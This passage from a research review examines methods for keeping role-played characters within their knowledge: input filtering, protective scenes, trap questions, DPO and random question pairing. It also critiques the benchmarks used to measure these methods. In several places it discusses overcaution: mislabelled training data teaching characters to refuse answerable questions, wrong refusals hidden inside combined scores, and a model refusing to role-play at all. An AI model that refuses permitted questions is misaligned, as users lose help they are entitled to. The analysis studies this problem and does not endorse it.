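Good behaviour also depended on incidental features of the prompt, so a test that uses a single format can make a model look much safer than it is. In a second prompt format, Gemma-4-31B did not leak inaudible speech. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description to match the main tests, net use rose from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a new set of scenes. The character description mattered more for Qwen3.8-27B, and changing it alone raised net use from 9 to 68 points. Changing four such features together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or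 below 1.

Zhang's scoring counts a leak only when a reply names the hidden object or place. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested whether hidden knowledge influences simulated survey respondents in subtler ways. They told versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 that the respondent had never heard of a real product, substance or organisation. In 192 answers to direct questions, the simulated respondents never claimed to know it. Yet they rated real items with a favourable record 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than made-up names of a similar form. They also rated household chemicals with an unfavourable record 0.57 points lower than the made-up equivalents.

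The effect is small, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that part of it may come from the names. Still, a character can deny knowing something and then act as though it knows it, and a test that looks only for the denial would miss this.

### Filtering what the model sees

Zhang compared several ways to keep hidden facts out of a character's replies. In the mildest, the model lists what the character can perceive and understand, then answers from the list. In the main tests, this cut net use of hidden facts by 65% on average and lowered permitted use, the share of replies that use information the character is allowed to have, by only 2 points. It worked only when the list left out the hidden fact. GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists for speech in languages the character didn't know, and six models listed inaudible speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases.

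Self-filtering goes further: the model first reduces the scene to what the character can observe, then replies from that reduced version. The character view does the same without relying on the model's judgement. The surrounding software already records who can hear, understand, see or read each event, so it can build the input from those records. It keeps every event the character can access and replaces the others with whatever the character can still observe of them. For Pascoe, the sailors' conversation would become a line stating that two men are speaking Spanish.

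The table shows results for six open-weight models on four kinds of hidden event. Leakage is net use in percentage points, and permitted use is a percentage of replies.

| Hidden event | Leakage: full input | Leakage: self-filter | Leakage: character view | Permitted use: full input | Permitted use: self-filter | Permitted use: character view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech out of earshot | 57.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 89.7 | 93.5 | 89.0 |
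| Speech in an unknown language | 31.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 91.5 | 62.9 | 87.8 |
| Unseen action | 45.7 | 22.2 | −0.1 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 80.5 |
| Private message | 56.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 53.0 | 90.9 |

Self-filtering let through most of the speech that was out of earshot and removed much that the character was allowed to know. Permitted use fell by 28.6 points for languages and 41.2 points for private messages, compared with 3.7 and 3.3 points with the character view. For instance, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to the fact that someone had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese.

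On a separate set of scenes, the character view reduced leakage across all 11 open-weight models from 60.7 points to zero. The hidden facts also stopped influencing where characters searched. Deleting the hidden event altogether prevented leaks just as well, but it also removed what the characters could still observe, so Pascoe would not know that the sailors had spoken at all. In four models, characters mentioned the observable part of an event in 32% of replies with deletion, compared with 100% under the character view.

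The character view depends on accurate records of what each character knows. Game software tracks who is in the room, but for a novel someone has to work out who knows what. Tang and colleagues tested how much these records matter, using the tags in their system for characters from novels. When they kept the facts but ignored the tags, correct refusals fell by 31 points, to 49.8%. When they shuffled the tags at random, refusals stayed fairly high at 77.2%, but correct answers to questions within the character's knowledge fell by more than half, to 30.5%.

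Limiting the input also helps a model match a character's ability. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told models to take a reading test as a Norwegian fifth-grader. The models got 96% to 99% of the answers right, while real pupils got 69%. Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap by capping how many statements a model could take from the text and making it answer from those alone.

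### Why dropping questions may not be enough

These filters all act on the model's input during use, so they don't change its knowledge of Python, whereas a suitability filter acts on the training questions. Neither Han and colleagues nor Zhang trained a model, so applying their results to training is an inference.

Suppose a model playing Pascoe says he does not know Python, but still writes the code when asked. If the teacher often makes the same mistake, it is worth dropping programming questions from the training data. But the remaining examples would pair questions that suit Pascoe with full answers, and none would show him recognising that he doesn't know something and stopping there. The model would have to learn to do that from other examples or carry it over from earlier training.

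Saxena and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the answers in the training examples matter. They adjusted a small set of a model's weights just before each test question. Training on a few related questions with their answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.4% to 54.4% on questions about what one person thinks another believes. Training on the same stories without the answers brought no improvement. But the answers added only about two points on the *SimpleToM* questions, and none of these tasks involves role-play.

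The proprietary models in Zhang's study show that a model can learn to respect a character's limits, although the study does not explain how their developers achieved this. Gemma-4-31B's collapse after a change of layout suggests that what a model learns may not carry over to other formats. A developer who adds refusals to the training data would probably need to vary the prompt format too. Otherwise, a model playing Pascoe might decline to write Python only when his profile follows a familiar template.

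The name of Pascoe's sister is a different problem. He knows it but his profile leaves it out, so there is no limit for the model to recognise or respect. Neither experiment tests how the model handles such omissions.

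## Training characters to say they do not know: Character-LLM, Ditto and ERABAL

A suitability filter would remove the programming question from Robert Pascoe's training data. A developer can instead keep the question and pair it with a good reply, such as Pascoe's line about the chapel concert. This requires questions that each character should not answer, and a way to stop the model from refusing questions the character should answer.

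### Scenes that press the character

In October 2023, Shao and colleagues, who coined the term "character hallucination", proposed reducing it by training characters to say they do not know. They trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open-weight model, for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. GPT-3.5 expanded each character's biography into 1,400 to 2,200 scripted scenes from their life.

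The training data for each character also included fewer than 100 "protective scenes", in which someone with a random name such as Lily or Miles keeps trying to make the character say things the real person would not. The prompt tells GPT-3.5 to keep the provocation subtle and suggests asking about relationships that never existed and things unknown in the person's era. The character should respond with ignorance and bewilderment, or with anger if the real person would be angry. For example, Lily might ask about a brother Pascoe never had, then ask why the two don't telephone each other. Scenes in the training data average about 13 turns, so the character has to keep resisting throughout a conversation.

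The team tested the models with 1,307 interview questions. GPT-3.5 worked out what the character could know, compared this with the knowledge in the replies, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the model avoided hallucination. The nine models scored better than Alpaca and Vicuna, two general-purpose chatbots built on the same LLaMA model. Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on neither the characters' lives nor the protective scenes, so the comparison does not show whether the protective scenes caused the better scores.

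Character-LLM gives only one example as evidence that the protective scenes work. When asked how to write a sorting program in Python, a Beethoven model trained without the scenes answered the question, while one trained with them replied that he did not understand it. Shao and colleagues also state that the scenes did not harm the rest of the model's performance, but they give no scores for a model trained without them.

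Protective scenes target knowledge leaks, and the Beethoven model still fabricated details. When an interviewer asked about his parents, he said his mother had helped him in his early years in Vienna, where she worked as a seamstress. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. The paper presents this reply as closer to how a real person would answer.

### Questions written for somebody else

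Writing new scenes for every character is slow. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster way to produce questions, called Ditto. It takes 3,902 characters from Wikipedia and pairs each with another at random. A language model reads both profiles, writes three questions that one character can answer but the other cannot because of their era, occupation, age or knowledge, and explains why. Each question produces an ordinary training example for the character who can answer it and a refusal for the other. In the paper's illustration, Alice from Wonderland gets one question about the Cheshire Cat and another about the cartoon *Family Guy*.

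The same model then writes the replies, so Ditto doesn't need a stronger teacher model. The prompt contains the character's full profile and an instruction to refuse unsuitable questions in character and explain why. Before fine-tuning the model on these conversations, Lu and colleagues replace the profile with a short line such as "You are Edward III of England, king of England." The model must then draw on its general knowledge of the character, which works for Edward III but not for Pascoe, who exists only in his profile.

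The test has 498 questions for 100 other characters. People labelled each question as inside or outside the character's knowledge, and GPT-4-Turbo judged whether the model refused it. The score is the share of questions on which the model did the right thing. Suppose a share u of the questions are out-of-persona, and the model refuses a share r of those and, wrongly, a share f of the others. Then

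accuracy = u · r + (1 − u)(1 − f).

Wrong refusals lower this score, but you cannot tell from the score alone whether a model made any. If half the questions were out-of-persona, a model could score 0.82 by refusing 64% of them and none of the suitable questions, or by refusing all of them and 36% of the suitable ones.

The table shows the accuracy of refusals before and after training, for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model.

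| Model size (parameters) | Both languages: before | Both languages: after | English: before | English: after | Chinese: before | Chinese: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 14 billion | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 72 billion | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

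Most of the improvement was in English, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse in Chinese. Even the largest model scored lower than GPT-4, which got 0.85 without Ditto's training.

Errors in the training data may have limited the models' performance. Annotators checked 400 of the generated questions, half meant to suit the character and half meant not to. Larger models met this requirement more often, but Lu and colleagues found noticeable errors even in the largest model's data and expect manual cleaning to help. A set of refusals therefore needs a check that each question is actually unsuitable for the character.

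Lu and colleagues also trained every size of model on data generated by every other size. The trained models learned to sound like the character even when a weak model had generated the data, but they always refused less accurately than the model that generated it. Data from a much stronger model improved a small model only slightly. The team concludes that correct refusal depends on the knowledge of the character already in the model.

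Part of the explanation may be that the teachers were given the full profile, while the trained models were given only one line. Without the profile, the smallest teacher's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.73, the same score that model got after training. Instructing that model to refuse unsuitable questions seems to have worked as well as fine-tuning it.

### Questions with a false fact inside

*ERABAL* objects that Ditto draws only a rough boundary around a character. *Family Guy* is so far from Wonderland that refusing questions about it may teach a model little, and the paper says such refusals are probably easy for language models anyway. The CHARM results make that doubtful, since even GPT-5.5 rarely refused questions about people from other worlds. But the objection does apply to questions about Pascoe's naval career, because Ditto's pairs of characters would rarely produce a question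 with a plausible mistake about his own life.

ERABAL hides an altered fact about the character in each such question, using several GPT-4 prompts. One has GPT-4 decide whether the next turn should be ordinary chat or a trap question, and it chose a trap about 65% of the time. Another keeps the topics varied, and a third has GPT-4 write the trap. In one of the prompt's examples, the character has just married and has no children. A good trap compliments him on how well he has educated his children and asks for advice, while asking why he hasn't had a child yet is a bad trap because it reveals the true fact. For Pascoe, a user might remark that a navy man must find the lighthouse quiet.

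Another prompt, which includes the original fact, generates the reply, and a verifier checks it against the profile. Annotators who read a tenth of the conversations found that 80% of the traps implied the false information and 74% hid it completely. The team kept the conversations whose traps failed, reasoning that they still work as ordinary in-character conversations.

The right response to a trap is usually a correction, so ERABAL trains a skill related to refusal but not identical to it.

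After ordinary fine-tuning comes a second stage, which uses pairs of replies. The model that writes the replies now receives the altered fact and produces a reply that accepts it. Pascoe's pair would be "I was never in it. I made barrels" and the fall from the rigging off Malta. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on such pairs by lowering

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

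Here y⁺ is the faithful reply and y⁻ the false one. π(y) is the probability the model now assigns to reply y, and π₀(y) is the probability it assigned before this stage. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. The loss falls as the faithful reply becomes more likely, relative to the false one, than it was before this stage. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model only on the faithful reply, whereas DPO also uses the false one as an example of what to avoid.

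The team tested the result with two measures. The first is boundary role-consistency, in which GPT-4 reads a reply to a trap and picks which of four characters gave it, so guessing would score 0.25. The team used ERABAL itself to make the 500 conversations in this test, which cover 90 characters. The second measure is refusal accuracy on Ditto's test. RoleBench, in the table, is a large general set of role-play examples.

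| Training data | Baichuan2-13B: boundary role-consistency | Baichuan2-13B: refusal accuracy | Mistral-7B: boundary role-consistency | Mistral-7B: refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role-play data added | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| RoleBench | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Ditto-style questions | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| ERABAL | 0.62 | 0.84; 0.88 after DPO | 0.61 | 0.85; 0.89 after DPO |

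The comparison with Ditto is weaker than it looks because the team did not have Ditto's data. It wrote Ditto-style questions for its own characters instead, and it had at most 190 characters, compared with Ditto's 3,902.

Boundary role-consistency also measures how recognisable a character is, not whether the character handled the trap correctly. Any of the four candidates could have said "I do not know", so the test may lower the score for the replies that Ditto's questions train models to give. In a separate check, when the team told GPT-4 exactly which information was false, its score rose only from 0.539 to 0.642. More than a third of the replies were still attributed to the wrong character, which suggests that something besides the traps limits the score.

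Refusal accuracy is more direct evidence. Training on RoleBench raised it by seven points for Baichuan2, more than training on the Ditto-style questions did, so part of any improvement may come from role-play training in general. The DPO stage added four points, or about 20 of the 498 questions. Human judges, who replaced GPT-4 on a fifth of the data, scored Baichuan2 at 0.67 before training, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.80 after DPO. By their scores, nearly all the improvement came from fine-tuning.

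ERABAL did not reduce fabrication on CharacterEval, a separate role-play benchmark. Scores for avoiding invented knowledge, which concern the world more than the character, fell from 2.80 to 2.78 for Baichuan2 and from 2.53 to 2.51 for Mistral. Scores for communication skills and empathy fell further, with Mistral's empathy dropping from 2.83 to 2.46. The team thinks role-play training weakened the models' original conversational ability. The models may instead have learned to contradict people, because the characters they were trained on met a trap in two turns out of three.

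### Penalising both mistakes

In *RoleMRC*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from Ditto's, built a test that penalises a character both for answering questions outside its knowledge and for refusing questions inside it. They had GPT-4o write 10,200 profiles and drew questions from a collection of about 800,000, each with accompanying passages of text. They used software to convert the profiles and questions into lists of numbers and measure how similar they were. The question most similar to a character's profile counted as inside the character's knowledge, and the least similar as outside it.

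For example, a web developer named Evan Brightcode is paired with a question about what a full-stack developer is (similarity 0.64) and one about foods that raise the platelet count (0.25). The similarity score works much like a suitability filter, except that the poorly matched question stays in the training data with a different kind of reply. In 2,000 examples, GPT-4o rewrites a stock refusal in the character's voice. In another 2,000, the character admits that the question is beyond their knowledge but tries to answer it anyway.

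In the test, GPT-4-Turbo scores each reply and is told whether the question falls within the character's background. A reply scores 1 if it correctly answers a question within that background or refuses one outside it, and 0 if it answers a question outside the background or refuses one within it. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 1.

| Model | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
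| Small model, developer's own chat version | 68.2 | 63.7 |
| Small model, fine-tuned on RoleMRC | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| Small model, fine-tuned and then DPO | 74.7 | 72.8 |
| Large model, developer's own chat version | 76.3 | 65.5 |

The small Llama and Qwen models have 8 and 7 billion parameters, and the large ones have 70 and 72 billion. After fine-tuning on RoleMRC, the small Llama scored the same as its ordinary chat version. DPO then added seven points, although the RoleMRC pairs teach style more directly than they teach when to refuse. The rejected reply in each pair is typically the plain wording from before GPT-4o added the character's voice.

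Small differences on this test may be noise. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues multiplied the activity of selected neurons in the Llama model by 0.999999, which should have almost no systematic effect, yet the model's score rose from 74.7% to 77.3%.

The labels are a more serious problem. For Jessica Thompson, a local business owner in the dataset, the least similar question is about converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, so it is labelled as one she can't answer. Many business owners could answer it, particularly with a relevant passage in front of them. A model trained on her refusal would learn to refuse too much, and a test with the same kind of label would score those refusals as correct.

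In Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MOA*, the rule against both mistakes becomes part of the training itself. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to the same question and training makes the better ones more probable. GPT-4o scores each reply for basic conversation, persona knowledge and style. With a single score r, the usual method compares each reply with the rest of its group:

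Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

A reply becomes more probable if its Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Averaging several scores into one r can hide which reply got the knowledge right, because replies scoring (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) all have the same average. If Pascoe explained Python in short, plain sentences, good marks for conversation and style could outweigh a zero for knowledge.

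MOA changes the weight of each type of score during training. The weight of score d is proportional to exp(βu_d), where u_d is the amount by which the group's current average exceeds the level predicted from recent steps, so the score improving fastest counts most. MOA also learns only from the largest set of replies whose ranking on that score agrees with their overall ranking. During training, the model writes some thoughts in character before it replies, and one of every 16 replies comes from GPT-4o.

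Liao and colleagues report results on RoleMRC's knowledge test for three small models. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses neither the in-character thoughts nor GPT-4o's replies.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| MOA without in-character thoughts | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
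| MOA without changing weights | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Full MOA | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The full method raised Qwen3-8B's score by 18 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by only two. No single component explains the pattern. Removing the thoughts lowered Qwen3-8B's score sharply but raised Llama-3.1-8B's, while removing the changing weights did not change Qwen3-8B's score.

These figures are not comparable with those in the RoleMRC paper. GPT-4o scores 0.46 here and 67.7% there, and the two teams used different judges. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o both set the rewards and judged the test, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4o's particular criteria for where a character's knowledge ends.

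The reward for persona knowledge also discourages invention by giving a low mark to a character who "confidently answers a question regarding an attribute that is not explicitly mentioned". By that standard, Pascoe should not say his sister is called Ann, because his profile doesn't name her. The reward could therefore stop him from making up her drowning, but it could also teach him to say he doesn't know his own sister's name.

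### The risk of refusing too much

None of these five papers reports wrong refusals as a separate rate. Ditto, RoleMRC and MOA count them, but combine them with wrong answers in one score. The small Llama's two RoleMRC scores, 68.2% and 67.8%, could therefore be close even if one includes more wrong refusals and the other more wrong answers.

Scores for avoiding hallucination are even less informative. RoleMRC tested 11 newer models on Shao's interview questions, and all of them scored between 6.56 and 6.97 out of 7 for avoiding hallucination on single questions. A model that says little about its character also has few chances to mention something the character shouldn't know. Humanish-Llama-3.1-8B had the third-highest score for avoiding hallucination, 6.95, but the lowest for recalling facts about the character, 4.63.

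Other evidence is mixed on whether better refusals make a character less informative. In Ditto's test, Xingchen, a commercial role-play system, refused more accurately than GPT-4 (0.87 against 0.85) but scored much lower for knowledge of its characters (5.9 out of 10 against 7.6). Lu and colleagues attribute the low score to a lack of knowledge, though needless refusals would also lower it. ERABAL's training, by contrast, raised Baichuan2's knowledge score from 4.3 to 6.3 while improving its refusals, so the two can improve together. Teaching the model to correct false premises may help, because a correction, unlike a refusal, requires a fact about the character.

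Refusal training teaches the behaviour that filtering leaves out, which matters for models that can detect when a question is beyond a character's knowledge but answer it anyway. However, wrong labels do more damage in refusal training than in filtering. Suppose a language model labels the question about trimming the lamp as one Pascoe can't answer, because his profile never mentions wicks. Filtering would lose one useful example, but refusal training would teach the role-play model to portray a lighthouse keeper who doesn't know how to trim his own lamp.

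## Training on questions paired with characters at random: OpenCharacter

*OpenCharacter* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from RoleRAG's) paired each training question with characters picked at random and had every character answer it. This makes it a useful example of role-play training with no suitability filter. Ditto, ERABAL and RoleMRC, by contrast, all needed some way to decide which questions a character should be able to answer.

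The team wanted a model that could play any character a user might invent, including characters absent from its training data. They reasoned that this would take a very large number of contrasting characters, more than human writers could supply.

### From one-line personas to 306,000 examples

The characters come from Persona Hub, a collection of one-sentence descriptions of imaginary people, usually covering their job and interests. Wang and colleagues used about 20,000 of the 200,000 descriptions released. A language model expanded each one into a profile with a name, age, gender, race, birthplace, appearance, general experience and personality. The model invented almost everything in these profiles, but they were written before training, so later replies can be consistent with them.

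The team then collected about 102,000 questions and instructions. Roughly half came with answers from LIMA and Alpaca, two public datasets for training general chatbots. The other 50,000 came from Persona Hub and had no answers. The team paired each question with three randomly chosen characters, which made about 306,000 examples, or some 15 per character.

Random pairing will often match a question with characters it doesn't suit. If a question suits a share q of the characters, the chance that it suits none of the three it is paired with is (1 − q)³. For a question that suits one character in ten, that chance is 0.9³, or about 73%.

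Wang and colleagues produced replies by rewriting and by generation. In rewriting, a language model receives the character's profile and an existing answer, and rewrites the answer as the character would give it. In generation, the model receives the profile and the question but no existing answer. Both prompts include an instruction to fit the reply to the character's language style, experience and personality. Neither includes a warning that the character may not know the answer, whereas Ditto's prompt included an instruction to refuse unsuitable questions.

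### Eleanor Whitfield and the brain cells

The paper illustrates the two methods with the character Eleanor Whitfield, a writer from Portland, and a LIMA question about whether brain cells can move. The rewritten reply puts LIMA's answer in Eleanor's voice and keeps most of its scientific detail. The generated reply also sounds like Eleanor but leaves out much of that detail.

Wang and colleagues judge that both replies align with the character. Her profile supports the voice and anything the replies draw from her work as a writer or her life in Portland, but it gives her no reason to know how cells migrate. Since the science is correct, the risk here is a knowledge leak. The leak is mild because a present-day writer could have read about the brain. It is less believable that she would recite the details of a specialist's answer, and the rewritten reply comes closer to doing that.

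The risk is greater for a character like Robert Pascoe, the lighthouse keeper of 1856. A language model asked to rewrite a correct answer about sorting numbers in Python as Pascoe would probably produce the same code in short, plain sentences. The prompt tells it not to change the user's words, and the original answer already contains the knowledge that Pascoe lacks. Generation gives the model more freedom, because it has to imagine how Pascoe "would address" the question. Either a puzzled reply about the chapel concert or working code would meet that request.

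A reply generated without an original answer to follow can also introduce new facts. The team counts this as a possible advantage, because a newer language model may draw on more knowledge than the writer of the original answer had. They also warn about generated knowledge for characters from fictional worlds, where real-world facts may not apply.

Rewriting existing answers and generating new ones are hard to compare fairly. The Persona Hub instructions have no answers to rewrite, so only generation can use them, and it can therefore train on about twice as many questions. Unless both models train on the same questions, a difference in scores could come from the extra questions rather than from how the replies were written.

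### Results on PersonaGym

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight chatbot, on their data and tested it on *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 200 personas. For each persona, GPT-4o picks fitting settings from a list of 150, such as a wedding or a hiking trail, and writes ten questions for each of five tasks. The tasks cover what the persona would do, why they did something, how they speak, whether they keep to their description, and how they respond to provocation. In Samuel and colleagues' own runs, two LLM judges scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the benchmark averaged their scores.

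The table compares the starting model with the best OpenCharacter model. The last two columns show the scores that Samuel and colleagues found for Llama-3 8B, with their standard deviations.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Samuel and colleagues' run | Standard deviation in that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic habits | 4.05 | 4.27 | 3.97 | 0.69 |
| Persona consistency | 4.54 | 4.51 | 4.77 | 0.37 |
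| All five tasks | 4.45 | 4.52 | 4.49 | 0.27 |

The model learned to sound more like its characters, which accounts for more than half of the overall gain, but it did not become more consistent with their descriptions. This fits the argument by Kim and colleagues, whose PICon system interrogates simulated people, that style and the consistency of what a persona asserts may need separate tests.

All three changes are small compared with the standard deviations, but they could still be real, because an average over many personas varies less than a single score. If the standard deviations measure variation among the 200 personas, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.07 for linguistic habits (√2 × 0.69/√200) and 0.04 for persona consistency. In that case, the gain of 0.22 in linguistic habits is probably real, but the loss of 0.03 in persona consistency could easily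 be chance.

More worryingly, the two teams' persona consistency scores for the same starting model differ by 0.23, which is several times the effect of training. The questions, prompts or judging may have been different. Scores from separate runs of PersonaGym are not comparable to the second decimal place.

The measured gain in linguistic habits also depends on how well LLM judges can tell whether a reply sounds like the character. In one of Samuel and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 played a 22-year-old London writer describing a painting. PersonaGym gave the reply 4.5, but human raters gave it 2.0 because nothing in it sounded like a Londoner or a writer.

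Wang and colleagues did not train a second model on only the questions that suited each character, so their results don't show whether filtering helps, and the flat persona-consistency score can't be attributed to random pairing. Another possible cause is that the model had a full profile to draw on in training but only a one-line persona in the test. A model that has learned to give replies rich in personal detail may keep doing so when the persona doesn't supply that detail.

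### How PersonaGym marks an invented detail

Whether PersonaGym could detect fabrication depends on its scoring rubric, but the paper prints the full criteria for only one task, expected actions. Liao and colleagues print a full five-point scale for persona consistency, which is part of the MOA reward that gives Pascoe a low mark for naming his sister. The scale very probably comes from PersonaGym, because the instructions around it match PersonaGym's template almost word for word.

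Here is how it would apply, read literally, if a user asked Pascoe what his sister is called. The replies are invented for illustration.

| Score | Criterion | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keeps to the description and adds no new, unrelated attributes | "I write to her every Christmas, sir. Her name is my own affair." |
| 3 | Generally fits, with needless elaboration on things the description does not mention | "I write to her every Christmas. Four pages, and she complains of my spelling." |
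| 2 | Adds an attribute, or confidently answers a question about one that the description does not mention | "Ann." |
| 1 | Contradicts the description, or adds several new attributes | "Ann. She drowned when I was a boy, and I keep the light for her." |

Replies with a minor deviation or ambiguity score 4. As written, the benchmark's scoring rules penalise fabricated details harshly, since a reply that invents a harmless name scores only one point more than one in which a drowned sister still receives letters.

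The one-line personas make this even worse. If a user asks "A 40-year-old musician from Moscow who collects vintage cars" which car he bought first, any specific answer adds a detail that the persona doesn't give. A judge could give the answer a 3 for elaborating on his hobby, or a 2 for being confident about something unmentioned. Contradictions are also harder to spot. If Pascoe's persona were only "a 54-year-old lighthouse keeper from Cornwall", the drowning wouldn't contradict it.

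Yet the average score is high, at 4.51. At most about 16% of the replies can have scored 2 or lower, even if every other reply scored a perfect 5, since (5 − 4.51)/(5 − 2) = 0.163. Either the models rarely invented attributes or the judges rarely marked them down for it.

Both are plausible. GPT-4o writes PersonaGym's questions to suit the persona and the setting, so few should be about something the persona could not know. A request for a Victorian lighthouse keeper to write Python code, for example, would rarely appear. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether OpenCharacter's random pairing of training questions with characters harms answers to mismatched questions.

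The judges use sample replies as well as the scoring criteria. For each question, a language model first writes a sample reply for every score from 1 to 5, and the judge picks the score whose sample is most like the reply being graded. If the sample for a 5 includes an invented name or anecdote, a reply with similar inventions may also get a 5, regardless of the criterion.

Some published examples suggest that invented details often don't lower a reply's score. In the task on linguistic habits, the persona was an unnamed Australian environmental lawyer. Llama-2-13B named her Sarah Jenkins, gave her the Wakka Wakka People as a client, and had her accuse a logging company called Timberline Inc. PersonaGym and the human raters both gave this reply 4.5, higher than the scores for the other two models. The task concerns speech, so the raters had no reason to object to the inventions, but the paper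 cites the specific references to indigenous people as one of the reply's strengths.

Liao and colleagues discuss a similar case. A model fine-tuned on a mixture of OpenCharacter and RoleMRC data played a 17-year-old from New Zealand who excels at robotics, and said he had tried to build a neural network that generates simple melodies. The project isn't in the persona. Liao and colleagues criticise the reply for being too technical for a teenager, but don't mention the invented project.

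Their training results also raise doubts about how well the score measures invention. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B, each on one kind of reward. The reward that contained the persona-consistency scale raised that score on PersonaGym from 4.71 to 4.83. A reward for style alone raised it nearly as much, to 4.79, although it did not reward the model for avoiding new attributes.

Automatic scores for persona consistency agree only partly with human ratings. In Samuel and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between the two was 0.85 for Llama-2-13B, 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.40 for Llama-2-70B. The automatic scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to fabrication. Claude 3 Haiku scored lowest of the ten models, at 3.47, because it often refused to play a character and said that it was an AI.

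PersonaGym can therefore show that OpenCharacter's training did not make characters break role or openly contradict a one-line description, but not how many fabricated details or knowledge leaks the model learned from the random pairs.

### The case for pairing at random

Random pairing has a real advantage that a filter could weaken. Three characters answer the same question, so the differences between the three replies can come only from the characters. And because chance decides who gets which question,

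P(character | question) = P(character),

which means that the question gives the model no clue about who is speaking. To predict the reply, it has to use the profile.

If a strict filter sent questions about lamp wicks only to lighthouse keepers, a model could learn to answer any question about wicks in a keeper's voice without reading the profile. Small models already tend to neglect the profile, so this risk is worth taking seriously, though nobody has measured it here. A looser filter would avoid most of the risk, since many questions, such as those about breakfast or grief, suit almost any character.

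Wang and colleagues also wanted to preserve the model's general skills. Rewriting lets a developer turn almost any existing training set into role-play data, including sets for mathematics and reasoning. A filter would remove many of those examples, which would be a mistake for some products. A user who gives a homework helper the manner of a Victorian lighthouse keeper wants working code in the keeper's voice, though the same reply would be a knowledge leak in a historical game. Which questions are unsuitable therefore depends on the product.

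Breadth is a weaker argument for assigning questions at random. Wang and colleagues report that having many diverse characters helped, and Persona Hub's full collection of about a billion personas would give them 50,000 times as many. But a developer can discard the pairs that don't fit whether there are 20,000 characters or 20 million.

Random pairing also requires no checking of whether a question suits a character. If each question suited one character in ten, finding three suitable characters for it would mean checking about 30 on average. For 102,000 questions, that is roughly three million judgements, compared with none for OpenCharacter. Choosing questions by fit, as the later system TailorRPA does, is worth that kind of effort only if the judgements are good and the resulting characters are noticeably more consistent.

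## Letting a language model choose the questions that fit: TailorRPA

OpenCharacter paired questions with characters at random. *TailorRPA* (Gao, Xing and Xu, 2025) instead had a language model read the character's profile alongside each question and grade the match. The questions were everyday requests for advice, explanations and short pieces of writing. *TailorRPA* discarded many of the poor matches but kept some to teach its characters to refuse. Two years earlier, RoleLLM had used a simpler filter that discarded every question with a low rating.

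### RoleLLM and the question about Krypton

*RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from OpenCharacter's, introduced the RoleBench dataset for 100 characters, most of them from film and television scripts. To teach a model about each character's life, the team gave GPT-3.5 either a description of the character or an extract from the script. GPT-3.5 then wrote questions for the character, answered them, and rated each question high or low, giving a reason.

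Questions based on the description are rated for "factualness", meaning the question is not arbitrarily made up. Questions based on the script are rated for "completeness", meaning the question identifies the people, places or events it refers to. The team added these ratings because, in early trials without them, GPT-3.5 often wrote questions that contained false facts or made sense only to someone who had just read the scene.

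The prompt illustrates factualness with sample questions for Tony Stark, the inventor who becomes Iron Man. A question about his favourite Iron Man suit rates high, because he has designed several. Questions about his life on Krypton and his NBA career rate low, because Krypton is Superman's home planet and the NBA has nothing to do with Stark's story. A question about fighting alongside his wife Mary Jane also rates low, because Mary Jane is Spider-Man's girlfriend. The filter targets false premises as well as topics outside the character's world.

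Wang and colleagues kept only the questions with a high rating, discarding 30%. They then deleted near-duplicates, which made up about 66% of the rest, leaving roughly 24% of the original questions (0.70 × 0.34).

The prompt's sample replies show what such a filter can keep out of the training data. Stark answers the Krypton question by explaining that Krypton is a fictional planet from DC Comics and that his own story is set in the Marvel universe. He corrects the premise only by revealing that he is a comic-book character. In another low-rated question, he is asked why he is angry about Spider-Man's behaviour, without the behaviour being specified, and he guesses that Spider-Man might have been reckless. A model trained on replies like these could learn to break character or to guess when information is missing.

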